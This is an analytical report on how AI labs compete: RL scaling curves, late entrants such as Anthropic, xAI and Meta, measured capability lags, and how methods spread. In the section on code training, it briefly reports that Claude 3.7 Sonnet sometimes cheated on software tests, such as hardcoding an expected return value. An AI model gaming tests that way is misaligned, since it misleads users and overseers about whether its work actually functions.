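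Followers probably moved quickly mainly because they knew the method worked and needed little time and computing power to try it. The main runs for R1-Zero and R1 took 278 hours in total, or less than 12 days, on 512 chips. A laboratory with a good base model could make several attempts in four months, whereas matching GPT-4 had required a huge new pretraining run. After January 2025, followers could also use the working recipe that DeepSeek had published. Anthropic and xAI released their models so soon afterwards that they can't have depended on it much, but Alibaba had three months to use it for Qwen3.

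### How long OpenAI stayed ahead

OpenAI announced its second reasoning model, o3, on December 20, 2024, a month before R1 came out and before most rivals had matched o1. It released o3 in April 2025. On Codeforces, a programming competition site, an early version of o3 had a rating of 2,724, higher than 99.8% of human competitors, while o1 had 1,673.

The improvement came mainly from more reinforcement learning. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI gave o1 extra training in programming and a hand-designed procedure for choosing which solutions to submit. That system scored 213 points, below the roughly 360 needed for a gold medal. o3 later scored 396 on the same problems, with the same limit of 50 submissions each and a much simpler procedure. It had learned to write a slow but reliable program and use it to check a faster one, without anyone designing that strategy.

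By Epoch AI's scores, each of OpenAI's leads was short. o1 held first place for 16 weeks before Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it. o3 held it for 12 weeks, until xAI's Grok 4 passed it in July 2025 by less than a point, well within the margin of error. GPT-5 took first place in August and, with its updates, kept it for 15 weeks, until Gemini 3 Pro passed it. But OpenAI was in first place for all but about 11 weeks of the 15 months between the release of o1-preview and that of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. It lost first place to Anthropic in June 2026.

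OpenAI's early start probably helped with o3, which it was already developing before rivals had a reasoning model. The early start is harder to credit for GPT-5, because by the summer of 2025 every major competitor was using reinforcement learning in much the same way.

### What more reinforcement learning buys

Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, and that xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. To find out what such increases achieve, they ran experiments totaling more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of mathematics problems. They found that the share of problems solved, R, followed an S-shaped curve

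R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, the model has made 90% of the gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid, so compute beyond that can add only the last 1%.

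The ceiling depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, computing the network's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some recipes that looked better in small runs had lower ceilings, so a laboratory could spend a great deal on the wrong recipe before finding out. This ought to favor laboratories with more experience.

But such experience is hard to keep private. The best recipe in the study, ScaleRL, combines methods that other developers had already published, including one from the Chinese company MiniMax. The curves also reduce trial and error, because the team could use the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run to accurately predict the score at 100,000. Rivals can now read all of this for free, a year after OpenAI hid its method.

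But producing that knowledge took money. The study used nearly three times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek's whole $294,000 budget covered, and on newer chips. Rich laboratories also benefit from their larger base models. A Llama 4 model with 16 expert networks surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that most laboratories will never get near the ceiling, because it lies far beyond the compute they can afford. In the range they can reach, a simpler law works about as well:

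R(C) = R₀ + B log(C / C_ref)

where C_ref is a reference amount of compute. Each doubling of compute then adds the same number of points. If two laboratories use the same recipe and base model, the one with ten times the compute stays a fixed distance ahead for as long as it can keep up that ratio. In mathematics, the forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute used to fit the curve, but they were less accurate for programming and planning, so neither law can safely predict the effect of another tenfold increase.

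Rising budgets for reinforcement learning also make it harder to copy a reasoning model as DeepSeek did with R1. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used less than 4% as much compute as its pretraining. A tenfold increase on the same base model would bring that to almost 40%, and a second would bring it to nearly four times the pretraining compute. A follower that could afford DeepSeek's runs in 2025 might not be able to afford runs that large.

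Spending more on compute hasn't always produced a better model so far. Epoch AI's speculative estimates put Grok 4's total training compute at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and GPT-5's at 6.6 × 10²⁵, about an eighth as much. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored almost three points higher. Even if those estimates are off by a factor of two or three, OpenAI used its compute more effectively than xAI, though the reason could just as easily be better data or pretraining as its head start in reinforcement learning.

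## How have late entrants reached the frontier?

Anthropic, xAI and Meta have all built models at or near the frontier after starting late or falling behind. Anthropic's founders had already built GPT-3 at OpenAI, xAI bought a huge number of chips quickly, and Meta spent heavily on new staff and methods after losing its place with Llama 4. Only Anthropic has stayed close to the top. Money and experienced researchers helped all three, but Inflection had both and still stopped competing at the frontier in 2024.

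Unless noted otherwise, the scores below are from Epoch AI's index as it stood in May 2026, so some differ by a few points from those in earlier tables. A five-point gap is large. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that when the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

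### Anthropic and the people who built GPT-3

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. They included Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, listed first and second on the scaling laws paper. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, became chief executive. Anthropic was late only as a company, because its founders had already learned how to train large models at OpenAI's expense.

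Anthropic took about three years to reach the frontier. It opened Claude to customers in March 2023, on the day OpenAI released GPT-4, and Claude 2 scored six points below GPT-4 that July. The table combines scores and compute estimates from Epoch AI.

| Anthropic model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Best rival at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 120 | GPT-4, 126 |
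| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 127 | GPT-4, 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7–3.6 × 10²⁵ | 130 | GPT-4o, 129 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 | o1, 143 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 143 | o3, 147 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | – | 150 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 155 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | – | 156 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158 |

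Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on the index for 12 weeks in the summer of 2024, until OpenAI released o1-preview, but Claude's lead over GPT-4o was well within the margin of error. Anthropic then fell behind, and its main releases from May to November 2025 were three or four points below the best rival model when they came out.

Epoch AI inferred its compute figures for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from test scores, so using them as evidence that Anthropic used compute efficiently would be circular. That includes the estimate that Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 with slightly less compute. Amodei's remarks about cost are better evidence. He said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that no larger or more expensive model was used in its training.

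Anthropic returned to first place in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then overtook the updated Fable 5.1, by 166 to 164. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 had matched Astra. Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two companies' newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also lead the index together.

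### Did training on code put Anthropic ahead?

From 2024 Anthropic concentrated on programming and on agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools. An upgrade to Claude 3.5 Sonnet that October raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 33% to 49%. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same day as Claude Code, a programming agent, and said it had optimized the model somewhat less for competition problems and more for the work that businesses do.

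Anthropic's models have usually been stronger at programming than their overall scores suggest. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compares the two leading models of September 2026 on software tests alone. Fable 5.1 scored 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164, although Fable was two points behind overall. Epoch AI warns that its general index can underrate specialized models, which may explain part of Anthropic's deficit in 2025.

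The lead in programming is narrow, though. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ran models on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's changes. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 46%, against 42% for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the other coding test in the firm's index. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led the firm's separate index of coding agents with a score of 80, against 77 for Claude Fable 5.

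Anthropic's safety report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is direct evidence that the company used reinforcement learning on code. Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes cheated on software tests and attributed this to reinforcement learning. For example, if a test expects a function to return 6, a model can write one that always returns 6. A model would learn this trick only if its training rewarded it for passing tests.

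This training may have produced Anthropic's lead, since the company's programming scores rose soon after it said it was concentrating on such work. But Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much compute it spent on coding tasks or published a comparison with a model trained without them, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Better pretraining or feedback from the many programmers who use Claude could also explain the results, and OpenAI and Google trained their models on code too.

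### How xAI bought scale

Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, more than three years after GPT-3. xAI's founding team came largely from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI, and included Igor Babuschkin, who had worked on AlphaStar. The company's main advantage was how quickly it could buy and install chips. By its own account, xAI built its Colossus data center in Memphis, with 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, in 122 days and doubled it to 200,000 chips in another 92 days.

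Epoch AI estimates that Grok-2, which xAI released in August 2024, took 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Its newer estimate for Grok 3, released six months later, is 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, down from an earlier 4.6 × 10²⁶. For Grok 4, released in July 2025, it gives a speculative estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It estimates that this training took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to running 200,000 chips for 51 days, and cost about $490 million. All the Grok 4 figures rest largely on vague public statements by xAI.

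Grok 4 scored 147 and narrowly led o3 for 29 days, until GPT-5 came out. xAI hasn't led since. In February 2026, Grok 4.20 was about a point and a half behind GPT-5.3 Codex, though Grok 4.20's score is uncertain by about six points either way. By July, xAI was called SpaceXAI, and its Grok 4.5 scored 54 on Artificial Analysis' own index, against 60 for Claude Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026).

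### What compute alone bought

Four models released within six weeks of each other in early 2025 allow a rough comparison. Grok 3's score is for the version xAI sold to developers, which didn't reason at length before answering.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Reasoning model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes | 140 |
| Grok 3 | February 17, 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | No | 139 |
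| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 142 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | No | 138 |

Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 used about the same amount of compute and scored within two points of each other. Compute, experienced staff and published methods apparently let xAI match OpenAI in pretraining at this scale within two years, despite OpenAI's accumulated experience.

But DeepSeek's R1 got the same score as Grok 3 with about a hundredth of the compute, because DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher with about a tenth of Grok 3's compute. Even if that estimate is too low, Anthropic's comments on cost imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used at most 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a third of Grok 3's total. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is less certain, since an earlier Epoch AI estimate, inferred from test scores, was only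 a sixth as large.

xAI's own models show the same pattern. From Grok-2 to Grok 3, compute rose about twelvefold and the score rose by eight points. From Grok 3 to Grok 4, total compute rose by only about 40%, but with the roughly tenfold increase in reinforcement learning the score again rose by eight points. How a company divided its compute evidently mattered more in 2025 than the size of the total.

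These comparisons count only the final training run and leave out the experiments that precede it. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, said on a podcast quoted by Transformer that a lab should be sure it has the right algorithm before committing to a large run. So the companies that beat xAI with smaller runs may have used a lot of compute to find better training methods. A newcomer can buy the chips for such experiments, but it can't quickly match the years of results its rivals already have.

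### Meta's fall and partial recovery

Meta began well behind OpenAI and caught up by the summer of 2024. Llama 2, released in July 2023, scored 13 points below GPT-4 but was popular because anyone could download it. A year later Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 47 times as much compute. It scored 129, level with GPT-4o and a point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No open-weight model had been this close to the frontier since OpenAI released GPT-4.

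Meta lost this position in nine months. In April 2025 it released Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 133 when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 145. Maverick wasn't especially badly trained for its size. It matched DeepSeek-V3 with about two-thirds of the compute, although Meta had also trained it on outputs from Behemoth, a much larger, unfinished model. But DeepSeek had already turned V3 into a reasoning model, and Meta had no equivalent.

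A shortage of money can't explain this, and Meta responded by spending more. In June 2025 it invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. It reportedly offered some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million. The laboratory's first release, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes it as a clean break from Llama. Muse Spark scored 155, less than three points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Meta kept the model's parameters private.

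Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) explains that the company had spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining methods. Meta extrapolated from small models, as OpenAI had done for GPT-4, and estimated that the new recipe could reach Maverick's level with less than a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that Maverick took 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the new recipe would need less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-3. This is Meta's own extrapolation, but it suggests that much of the company's problem had been its methods. Meta also reported that success on its training tasks rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of reinforcement learning steps, much like the simpler law for reasoning models.

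Meta's recovery was uneven. Meta acknowledged that Muse Spark was weaker at programming and long agentic tasks. The Decoder reports that it scored 1,427 on GDPval-AA, a test of office work, while GPT-5.4 scored 1,676. If these are standard Elo ratings, as in chess, GPT-5.4 would win about four out of five comparisons. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 was still 11 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. By September, on a revised scale, Muse Spark 1.3 was about level with GPT-6 Astra and three points behind Claude Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis's *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

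Meta then used its resources to build a larger model. *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes models that Meta trained at Prometheus, a data center with a power capacity of about a gigawatt. Meta compared Muse Wonder Full with the smaller Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks it had targeted in post-training and on tasks it hadn't. When the two models did equally well on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the others. Meta attributes this to the larger base model. If that is right, a single benchmark could understate the benefit of additional pretraining compute, though Meta chose both sets of tasks.

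Even so, Meta hasn't fully caught up. Its Muse Wonder Full came first on one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's October index. But Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places overall, and Google was sixth with 50 points, so Meta was at least eight points behind Claude Opus 5.5's 58.

### Entrants that fell away

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan, one of the researchers behind AlphaZero, and the investor Reid Hoffman. The company raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 from investors including Microsoft and NVIDIA. That November it announced Inflection-2, which it had trained with 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of GPT-4's estimated compute. In March 2024 it released Inflection-2.5, which it said came close to GPT-4.

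Less than two weeks later Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their staff, and Inflection stopped competing to build the best model. Inflection had trained its models with nearly as much compute as Claude 3 Opus, which came out the same month and used an estimated 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But Inflection had little revenue from its chatbot and would have had to pay for a much larger model next.

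The French company Mistral is still in business but has lost its place near the frontier. Its founders included Arthur Mensch, who had worked on Chinchilla, and two of the researchers behind Meta's first Llama model. In July 2024 Mistral Large 2, trained with about as much compute as GPT-4, scored 128, two points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In May 2025 Mistral Medium 3 scored 135, 12 points below o3. Mistral released its first reasoning models in June 2025, nine months after o1-preview, and the small version scored 133.

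### What the successful entrants had in common

Anthropic, xAI and Meta's new laboratory all hired people who had trained large models elsewhere. This was probably necessary, but it can't have been enough, because Inflection and Mistral had such people too and did not reach the frontier. The three successful entrants applied training methods that other laboratories had already shown to work, which spared them some of the pioneers' false starts. None of them entered with a fundamentally new method of its own.

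The late entrants that reached the frontier also had funding that grew as fast as the cost of competing. In March 2024 Anthropic passed GPT-4 with a model trained on about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Of the models that took first place in the summer of 2025, Grok 4 used roughly 30 times as much compute and GPT-5 roughly four times as much. A company that had raised a billion dollars could afford one good model, but it needed a rich parent company, a rich founder or rapidly growing revenue to pay for the next few.

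The successful companies also adopted reasoning models quickly. xAI and Anthropic released theirs within six months of o1-preview. Meta did not and fell behind, and its recovery began with a reasoning model. For a late entrant, switching quickly to a new method seems to have mattered more than long experience with the old one.

Anthropic's longer stay at the top is harder to explain. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier in November 2026 as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three have roots in the first large language models, so early experience may still help. But Anthropic has also had two more years than xAI to build its team and methods, and its focus on programming brought in revenue that could fund larger models.

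## How long does it take rivals to match a leading model?

Since mid-2024, another frontier lab has usually matched the best model within four months, and often within weeks. The best open-weight models have trailed by roughly four to seven months, and by longer on tests with private questions. Published estimates differ mainly because researchers define catching up differently.

### From scores to months

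To measure a capability lag, researchers take the follower's score and find the last date on which the leader's score was no higher. If the follower releases a model in June that only matches the leader's January level, it is five months behind. This lag doesn't measure how long the follower will take to match the leader's newest model, which nobody can know until it happens.

The lag also grows until the follower's next release. If Birch released nothing more, it would be seven months behind by August. A lag measured on release day is therefore shorter than one averaged over the year.

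### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

To place models that took different tests on one scale, Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows the curve

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

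If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and s is 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 scores 50%, and one with a capability of 160 scores 73%. But a rise from 190 to 200 lifts the score only from 98% to 99%, a difference that random variation in scores can easily hide. Researchers call such a test saturated, and the index needs newer, harder tests to tell the best models apart.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, then scores every other model relative to those two. Scores also change between versions of the index, which is why GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in Lee's September 2026 comparison and 169 a month later.

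### The main estimates

Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI, but the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, published its own for cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The table gives 90% confidence intervals in brackets where Epoch AI published them.

| Source and date | Followers | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
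| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models since January 2023 | 3.5 months (1.1–5.3), or 7 points (0–14) |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points (7–11) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models in cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models in reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
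| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models in cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

Mantell and Stewart write that the gap between open and closed models widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, but the evidence for this is weak. The increase from 3.5 to 4 months is well within the uncertainty, and Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates. In October it averaged the gap over capability levels, and in May it averaged over days. Because the gap grows between releases, averaging over days would probably have given a longer gap even if nothing else had changed.

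The lag for Chinese models is longer than the lag for open-weight models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Part of the reason is that Epoch AI used a stricter rule for Chinese models, which had to come within one point of the American model. In the October study, a follower had caught up if the difference in scores was statistically insignificant, which can allow a gap of several points. Another reason is that Meta's Llama models shortened the open-weight lag in the early years but didn't count as Chinese.

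Chinese models took 14 months to match GPT-4, their longest lag. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and no Chinese model had passed it by that December. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored about a point higher.

### Cybersecurity

AISI tested open-weight models on two kinds of hacking task and found that their lag behind closed models differed between the two. On 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse in the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model in cybersecurity even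 when it was new.

Open-weight models may therefore lag further on long tasks than on short ones. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But AISI warned that GLM-5.2's result didn't show whether open-weight models would soon match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Open-weight models still hadn't matched it by October. Mantell and Stewart report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had meanwhile reached 171. Some of these scores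 are based on only a few tests.

CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out, but still well below the strongest closed American models.

### Public tests, private tests and missing models

In a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind closed models on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Private benchmarks are harder to prepare for. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark by training it on similar problems, which raises its score more than its general ability. The analysis measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each score threshold, with thresholds usually set five percentage points apart.

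Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores. Still, the difference between the two groups is large, and Epoch AI also thinks open-weight developers probably tune more aggressively to public tests. Similarly, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests SemiAnalysis chose, but SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Fable for their daily work.

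Missing models distort the estimates in both directions. Leaving out unreleased models makes the closed laboratories' lead look too small. But Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate made the lead look larger than it was, because it left out gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, two open-weight models that had too few published results to score and were probably better than the ones it included.

### Why an eight-point gap counted as four months

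Epoch AI compares the eight-point gap of early 2026 to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI estimates a lag of only four months because of two choices in its method.

The measured lag depends partly on when counting starts. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on April 20, 2026. The frontier was at about 150 from GPT-5's release on August 7, 2025, until Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on November 18. Epoch AI counts from the last day on which the frontier was no better than the follower, so it would start in November, not August, and put Kimi K2.6 five months behind at release.

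The other choice is to count near misses as matches. Epoch AI does this by bootstrapping, which means randomly resampling its benchmark results many times and recalculating the index each time. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. Kimi K2.6 scored 2.6 points less than GPT-5.2 Pro, but both scores are uncertain by more than that. If it passed the 5% test against GPT-5.2 Pro, it would count as matching the frontier as it stood until GPT-5.3 Codex came out on February 5, so its lag on release would be only two and a half months.

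Epoch AI averaged the lag over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. The average was four months under the 5% rule and six months when the open-weight model had to have the higher score. Six months is closer to what most people mean by being behind, because a model that scores higher in only 5% of the recalculations is probably worse.

### Is catching up getting faster?

SemiAnalysis concludes that the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed models halves with each new era of language models. The firm divides the history of language models into early scaling, reasoning, and the current agentic era. It gave each era its own set of tests and timed how long open-weight models took to match the era's first closed model.

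| Era | First closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken | Average time between leading releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months | 213 days |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | Updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months | 120 days |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months | 51 days |

The 17 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to software developers.

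SemiAnalysis measures the time to match a fixed model, while Epoch AI and the analysis of 17 benchmarks measure the distance to a frontier that keeps moving. Because the leaders kept improving, followers could match older models sooner without closing the gap, which Epoch AI found was roughly steady and the analysis of 17 benchmarks found had grown since January 2025. Llama 3.1 405B took almost a year and a half to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on Epoch AI's index it was only about a point behind the best closed model at release. Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 in under five months, but it was six points behind the best closed model at release. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to almost eight points.

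The last column of the table suggests the same thing. Catching up took about 2.4 times the average interval between leading releases in the early scaling era, 2.2 times in the reasoning era and 2.9 times in the agentic era. Followers haven't become faster when measured in the leaders' releases, although each new release may now be a smaller step.

The halving is also less certain than it looks, because it rests on three cases and depends on which model counts as the first of its era. For example, GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's own agentic tests, and an open-weight model took six months to match GPT-5.2. Epoch AI's index shows no speedup between the last two eras. The original R1 passed o1-preview after 4.3 months, and GLM-5.1 matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.4 months.

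### Why copying may not close the gap

A simple equation shows how a follower can copy quickly and still stay behind. Let G be the gap in points. Suppose the leader gains a points a month through its own work, the follower gains b points through its own work, and the follower also copies a share δ of the gap each month. Then

dG/dt = (a − b) − δG

The follower copies more when it is further behind, because there is more left to copy. The gap stops changing when the follower copies each month exactly as much as the leader adds to its lead, which happens at

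G = (a − b) / δ

The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from about 135 in September 2024 to 159 in April 2026, or roughly 1.2 points a month, so 1.2 is a reasonable value for a. Nobody has measured b or δ, but if b is 0.4 and δ is 0.1, the lasting gap is (1.2 − 0.4) / 0.1, or 8 points. At that gap, the follower gains 0.4 points a month from its own research and 0.8 from copying, so it improves as fast as the leader but never catches up.

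If the leader gains 1.2 points a month, a gap of 8 points is a lag of 6.7 months. In general, the lag in months is G/a, or (1 − b/a)/δ. If both laboratories doubled their own rate of progress, the gap would double to 16 points, but the lag would still be 6.7 months. If the follower also copied twice as fast, the gap would stay at 8 points and the lag would fall to 3.3 months, so the lag can shrink even when the gap in points doesn't change.

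A breakthrough widens the gap temporarily. Suppose a new training method increases the leader's advantage from 8 points to 20. With the same numbers, the extra 12 points halve about every seven months, so the gap falls to 14 points after seven months and 11 after fourteen, then continues back towards 8.

The equation also helps explain why Llama 3.1 got so close in 2024. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the top score rose only from 126 to 130, or less than 0.3 points a month. A follower gaining 0.4 points a month from its own research would have caught up even without copying. SemiAnalysis attributes the slow progress to OpenAI designing GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter.

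This is only a rough model. Real scores rise in jumps, and a follower's own research may depend on what the leader has published. We also can't infer how much followers copy from the size of the gap, because different combinations of b and δ produce the same gap. With b at 0.8 and δ at 0.05, the lasting gap is again 8 points, although the follower does twice as much of its own research and copies half as fast.

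### How long each leading model stood alone

Frontier laboratories have matched each other faster than open-weight developers have matched them. The table, based mainly on the May 2026 version of Epoch AI's index, shows how long each model led before another laboratory's model matched or beat its score. It omits Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, which each led for at most ten weeks in the first half of 2024.

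| Leading model | Released | First match by another laboratory | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | o1-preview | 12 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 19 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | o3 | 3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Grok 4 | 12 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | GPT-5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 15 |
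| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 14 |

No model since GPT-4 has led for more than 19 weeks before a rival matched it, and half of the later leads in the table lasted eight weeks or less. OpenAI built eight of the thirteen models listed, and Google built three.

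Many of these dates depend on tiny differences in score, such as Grok 4's lead over o3. Gemini 3.1 Pro held first place for two weeks in one version of the index, but it never leads in a later version, which puts it about a point behind GPT-5.3 Codex.

We can also learn little about copying from the shortest leads. OpenAI can't have copied Gemini 3 Pro and trained a better model in 23 days, so it must already have been working on GPT-5.2. Leads this short mainly show that several laboratories were improving at a similar pace and releasing models at different times.

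### The order in November 2026

In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index with 169 points, according to Mantell and Stewart. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored a record 174. About a week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with it.

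Other tests separate the two, but not always in the same order. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 points and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. However, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found it weak at software engineering. Anthropic and OpenAI were therefore about level in November, with Google close behind.

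## How do methods pass from one laboratory to another?

Laboratories learn methods from rivals' papers, from the people they hire, from seeing that something works, and from the outputs of rivals' models. The leading American laboratories publish much less than they used to. Training on a rival's outputs has become the most disputed route. It can save a follower a lot of compute, but probably not enough to make up for having only a tenth as much as the rival. Theft has also happened, though no documented case explains how a laboratory reached the frontier.

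### Papers

A research paper can give a rival the algorithm, the settings and a list of what failed. Laboratories once published most of this, and rivals used it quickly. Meta, for instance, adopted the ratio of text to parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper within a year.

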